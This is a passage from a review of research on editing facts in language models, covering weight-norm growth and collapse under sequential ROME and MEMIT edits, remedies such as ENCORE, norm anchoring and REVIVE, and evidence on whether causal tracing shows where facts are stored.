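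Why do the weights grow? Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derived a simple rule for the case where C is the identity. After edit n,

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖kₙ‖²

so the matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the output it replaces. In their measurements it usually is. The editor also finds each new value by adding a correction to the current output, and a larger matrix gives larger outputs. The next value is therefore longer still, and writing it enlarges the matrix again. Liu and colleagues calculate that this loop makes the norm grow roughly exponentially, and their MEMIT runs on Llama3-8B and GPT-J fit that curve well.

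*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves a different growth law for methods like MEMIT, which ignore earlier edits: the upper limit on the norm rises only in proportion to the number of edits. The proof assumes that residuals never exceed a fixed size, and the feedback loop would break that assumption. Neither law fits every run. In GPT-J, Zhang and colleagues saw the norm of one MEMIT-edited matrix rise from 106 to 5,590 in the first 2,000 edits, then more slowly to 20,947 by 10,000.

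The damage also depends on which directions in the weight matrix change, not only on the size of the change. Zhang and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate input-output directions ranked by strength. They added random changes of equal size to different groups of directions in Llama3-8B. Changes to the strongest directions badly damaged general performance, while changes to the weakest did little damage. During sequential MEMIT editing, the strongest directions gradually rotated, and by 2,000 edits they were almost at right angles to their original orientations. The model collapsed over the same period, so the rotation is a plausible cause, but the editing run alone does not separate its effect from that of norm growth.

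### How far the remedies reach

AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge by restricting each update to the null space of a sample of the model's keys. These are the directions in which the sampled keys have no component, so the update leaves their outputs unchanged. Outputs for keys outside the sample can still change, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that these changes build up over a sequence of edits. AlphaEdit also takes earlier edits into account and outlasts MEMIT in most tests, but on Llama3 models it still broke down after about 2,000 edits in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, 4,000 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 8,000 in Zhang and colleagues'. Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time, while Zhang and colleagues used batches of 100.

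ENCORE, from Gupta and colleagues' 2025 paper, targets norm growth. It adds a term to MEMIT's objective that penalises moving the matrix away from its original weights. It also stops optimising each new value as soon as the new answer is the most probable one. Without that stop, MEMIT gave edited facts an average probability of 77% in Llama3-8B, compared with 49% for facts the model had learned in training. After 10,000 edits, MEMIT's overall score was 50.1. Early stopping alone raised it to 57.2, the norm penalty alone to 71.9, and both together to 73.7. The model also kept roughly its original downstream performance. Because the penalty alone produced most of the improvement, this is the best evidence that norm growth causes damage rather than just accompanying it.

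Liu and colleagues' method, norm anchoring, rescales every new value to a fixed length before writing it. They set the length from trial edits on the original model, so a growing matrix can no longer produce ever longer values. They tested it on all 20,877 edits in their version of CounterFact, updating the weights separately for each. Adding it to AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B postponed collapse from 4,000 edits to beyond the end of the dataset. Adding it to MEMIT postponed collapse only from 400 edits to 1,500. One would expect this difference if there are two problems, because anchoring stops the feedback loop but MEMIT still overwrites its earlier edits. Performance on most language tasks stayed stable to the end, although paraphrase detection declined noticeably.

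Zhang and colleagues' REVIVE instead removes the part of each update that overlaps with the strongest directions of the original matrix. It also keeps the norm down. The GPT-J matrix whose norm reached 20,947 under MEMIT reached only 163 with REVIVE. Llama3-8B kept about 86% of its general performance after 10,000 edits across the methods they combined with REVIVE.

These methods prevent collapse much better than they protect similar facts. The scores below are for Llama3-8B on CounterFact:

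| Method | Edits | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0 | 7.2 | 89.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| MEMIT | 10,000, in batches of 100 | 62.3 | 48.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000, in batches of 100 | 95.6 | 62.2 | Zhang and colleagues |
| ENCORE | 10,000, in batches of 100 | 88.8 | 60.1 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Norm anchoring | 20,877, one at a time | 98.0 | 60.4 | Liu and colleagues |

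All three remedies end with a neighbourhood score near 60, about 30 points below the unedited model and close to r-ROME's score on GPT-J. The phrase "without model degradation" in the ENCORE paper's title is therefore true of the general language tasks but not of facts about similar subjects.

The longest edit sequences come from a different kind of editor, one that uses lifelong normalisation. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this method. For each fact, the editor computes the gradient that shows how a layer's output should change. It uses the running average and spread of all gradients so far to put the new one on a common scale, then solves for a weight change with a penalty on its size. The paper's version, StableEdit, begins with warm-up edits to make these statistics reliable. It refines an earlier editor, UltraEdit, so its success does not show that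 ROME or MEMIT can handle as many edits.

They made 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 per update, using real facts from Wikidata. Efficacy ended at 72.4%, compared with 24.9% before editing. They tested general language ability only up to 30,000 edits, and it stayed close to its original level over that range. They call normalisation the core of this stability because scores collapsed when they removed it. In that test, however, Mistral-7B's efficacy fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, almost exactly the unedited model's score, and its other scores also returned to their original levels. Without normalisation, the edits had barely changed the model. The test therefore shows that this editor needs normalisation to write facts, but it doesn't show how much normalisation protects the model from damage.

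## Do these failures count against causal tracing?

These failures mostly do not count against causal tracing. They show that edits at the traced layers are less precise than single-edit tests suggested. But causal tracing is done on an unedited model, so damage from later edits cannot overturn its results. The best evidence against using tracing to choose where to edit comes from single edits.

Four claims need separate tests, because evidence against one can leave the others intact:

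- Mediation: when a model recalls a fact, the answer depends on what the middle MLPs output at the subject's last token.
- Storage: the weights of those MLPs hold the fact.
- Guidance: tracing shows which layer to edit.
- Precision: an edit there changes the chosen fact and little else.

Causal tracing directly supports the claim that certain activations mediate factual recall, but it can't establish where facts are stored, because it manipulates only activations, not weights. Meng and colleagues therefore relied on ROME's success to support the claim about storage.

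### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested fact by fact whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. For many facts, this recovery peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit (counting the first layer as 1). Some of these peaks were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

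They then used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers. Their rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability, divided by the largest rise possible. It averaged 99% at layer 6, the usual choice, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

If causal tracing showed where to edit, edits at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there. But the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, slightly opposite to this prediction, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

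The 94.7% probably reflects little more than the failure of edits at the last layer, since scores were near the maximum at every other layer, which also left tracing very little to explain. Paraphrase scores varied more, but tracing still added only 2.4 points to the 27.9% that layer explained. For neighbourhood scores, layer explained 1.1% and tracing added 0.5 points, so neither helped predict which edits would affect similar subjects. Hase and colleagues found much the same with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

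Perhaps editing is simply a different task from tracing. Tracing starts with a noisy subject and restores the true answer, while editing starts with a clean prompt and installs a false one. To bring them closer, Hase and colleagues devised four altered editing tasks, shown here for the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

- Tracing Reversal makes the model answer the clean prompt with whatever it had answered when the subject was noisy.
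- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact Forcing makes the model answer "Spain" even when noise obscures the subject.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested each task with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Tracing results were noticeably linked to edit success only for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where they explained an extra 2.7 percentage points of the variance in edit success with one layer tuned and 3.2 with five. In every other case they added 1.5 points or less. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

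The claim that causal tracing can guide editing therefore fails for individual facts, but a weaker version holds. Tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, and Hase and colleagues accept that ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits work in so many places because an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

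This is close to the original conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. Supporters of localisation can fairly reply that the conjecture already predicted edits would work in many layers, so this result doesn't refute the idea that layers store facts. But if an edit can succeed in a layer that didn't hold the fact, success is no longer evidence that the layer held it. And if any middle layer will do, tracing can't help choose where to edit an individual fact. The conjecture also covers only middle layers, whereas ROME also scored above 96% at layers 1 and 25 of 28.

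Hase and colleagues also don't show where facts are stored. They use tracing as their measure of storage, so their results show that tracing and edit success don't match, but not which better indicates where facts are stored.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit could succeed in a layer that has no role in recalling the fact. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL turns 6,400 numbers into 1,600, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in its input don't affect its output. The input still varies between subjects along some of these directions, and an edit can make the output depend on them.

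As a toy example, suppose a layer receives (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum, and its matrix passes on only the second number. The output is 0 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. An edit could then make the matrix add the first number to the second, which changes the output to 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. If later layers react to that difference, the model's answer can change, even though the layer held no relevant fact before the edit.

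Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. They approximated real ROME edits with interventions along a single direction in the MLP's activations, and the two matched closely in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. When they removed the part of each direction that the original matrix maps to zero, rewrite scores fell below 0.001. They conclude that ROME can work whether or not the edited layer stored the fact, and they offer this as the explanation for Hase and colleagues' result. They don't consider this a fault in the edit, which is supposed to change the model, but they think it is an illusion to infer from an edit's success that the layer stored the fact.

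Their evidence shows that ROME can work this way, but not that its usual edits do. They checked only the rewrite score and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, and the close match starts above layer 17, the layer ROME normally edits in this model.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The dispute is mainly about when an intervention reveals how a model works. The narrower point about editing, that a rank-one edit can create a link that wasn't there, doesn't depend on how "illusion" is defined.

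In one example from Benz and colleagues, the edit also seems to override the old fact rather than replace it. In unedited GPT-2 XL, words associated with South Africa first appeared among the top candidates for Elon Musk's birthplace at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact in its original place, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one, but this is only one case.

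### What does repeated editing add?

These failures count most clearly against precision. Neighbourhood scores fell steadily in the 2024 experiment, well before the models collapsed. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues looked for the cause by training a two-layer transformer on an invented world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings. The model's internal representations formed rings too. Editing one fact with ROME distorted the representations of other entities, and the distortion was worse when the edit moved an entity further round its ring. Nishi and colleagues saw similar effects for days of the week in Llama and Mamba models. Precision can therefore fail without a long sequence of edits, at least where facts are closely linked.

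The argument that the edited layers don't store the facts is less direct. Gupta and colleagues argued in 2025 that edits succeed partly because the edited layers outweigh the rest of the network. If so, the success of an edit late in a sequence is poor evidence that those layers ever stored the fact, though the paper doesn't draw this conclusion itself. The inference applies only to late edits, because a normal first edit works while hardly changing the norm of the matrix.

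Some of the failures are not evidence about where facts are stored. Correcting ROME's code stopped the sudden collapses while the edit stayed at the same layer, so the collapses don't count against any of the four claims.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *WilKE*, had blamed the choice of layer instead. They found that editing some facts caused very large weight changes at ROME's default layer but much smaller ones at other layers, and that tracing placed these facts in earlier layers. Their editor picks a layer for each fact by how well the fact's key matches what that layer retrieves. Over 1,024 edits, it improved overall performance over existing methods by 46.2% on GPT-2 XL and 67.8% on GPT-J.

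WilKE's advantage probably came partly from avoiding the coding error, so it supports locating facts one by one less than it seems to. The WilKE paper came out a month before the error was reported, and the facts it describes behave just like the disabling edits. Choosing another layer might still help with these facts, because corrected ROME rarely installs them on the plain prompt. When Hu and colleagues removed these facts, the slow damage continued.

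The slow damage doesn't refute storage either, because even in a correctly located linear memory, editing one fact would change the outputs for others with overlapping keys. Storage and mediation could therefore both still hold, even though edits are not precise.

### Do long-run successes support tracing?

These failures don't count against causal tracing. ENCORE modifies MEMIT to do less damage but chooses layers the same way, so a better location can't explain the improvement. The same is true of norm anchoring, which Liu and colleagues added to existing editors. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* attributes stability to how successive updates combine.

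Some successful editing methods don't use tracing. *HiEdit* uses reinforcement learning to choose different layers for different facts, and in its examples from Llama-3-8B, both early and recent edits still worked after 20,000 edits. Gupta and colleagues' 2025 paper describes choosing the layer either by tracing or by trying every layer.

A direct test would compare the damage from long sequences of edits at layers that tracing favours with the damage at layers it does not. No published study appears to have done this. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) did part of it in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*. Citing Hase and colleagues' result, they did not use tracing to choose a layer, and instead made 1,000 separate edits at each layer of Llama-3-8B. Layer 1, the second from the bottom, gave the best overall results, with a score of 94.15 for ROME. Layer 1 was also best in Llama-2,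 although earlier work had recommended layer 5. But Yoon and colleagues ran their sequential tests only at layer 1, so they can't show whether the model would have withstood more edits at other layers.

Those sequential tests also give only mixed support for large batches. Four batches of 1,024 facts gave a better overall score than one batch of 4,096, although the single batch did less harm to similar facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* found a clear advantage for batch editing when it spread the edits over five layers. Yoon and colleagues edited only one layer, which may explain some of the difference.

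The closest direct comparison is in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026). It compares layers chosen by analysing gradients with layers chosen by causal mediation analysis, the general approach behind causal tracing. The gradient-based choice scored 7.9% higher on average over ten sequential edits to each of three models. Ten edits are too few to reveal the damage that builds up over hundreds or thousands.

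The harm apparently depends on the edited layers in combination, so it may also be wrong to look for one badly chosen layer. Anand took the changes that MEMIT had made to several layers and applied either one layer's changes alone or all but one layer's. In both cases, the model's ability to judge evidence suffered much less than under the full update.

### Could another kind of localisation work better?

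*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that these failures do count against causal tracing. It distinguishes methods that measure only a component's effect on the final answer, such as causal tracing, from methods that first identify the steps of recall. In this account, some MLPs look up a fact and add it to the subject's representation, and later components extract it as an answer. Causal tracing tends to pick out the extraction components, and editing those may hide a fact without removing it.

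They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, partly with facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the model's activations, and chose the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned either these layers or the components that tracing selected, with the same number of trainable weights in each case.

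When Guo and colleagues changed the sports of individual athletes, only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other localisation methods by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half would return. As much as 63% of the lost accuracy came back after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. After the tracing-guided edits, classifiers could still predict the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers. Localisation mattered much less when the researchers reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf.

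These tests are better evidence about where facts are stored than edit success alone, because they check whether the old fact is still somewhere in the model. They also favour part of Meng and colleagues' original account, that MLPs add facts to the subject's representation, but count against using causal tracing to find the right MLPs. That reading is an inference; Guo and colleagues conclude that localisation can help editing if it follows the mechanism of recall. They used fine-tuning throughout, so ROME and MEMIT might not benefit in the same way. Their one sequential test covered only 64 facts, in four groups of 16, and cannot show whether editing the lookup layers would avoid the gradual damage from repeated edits.
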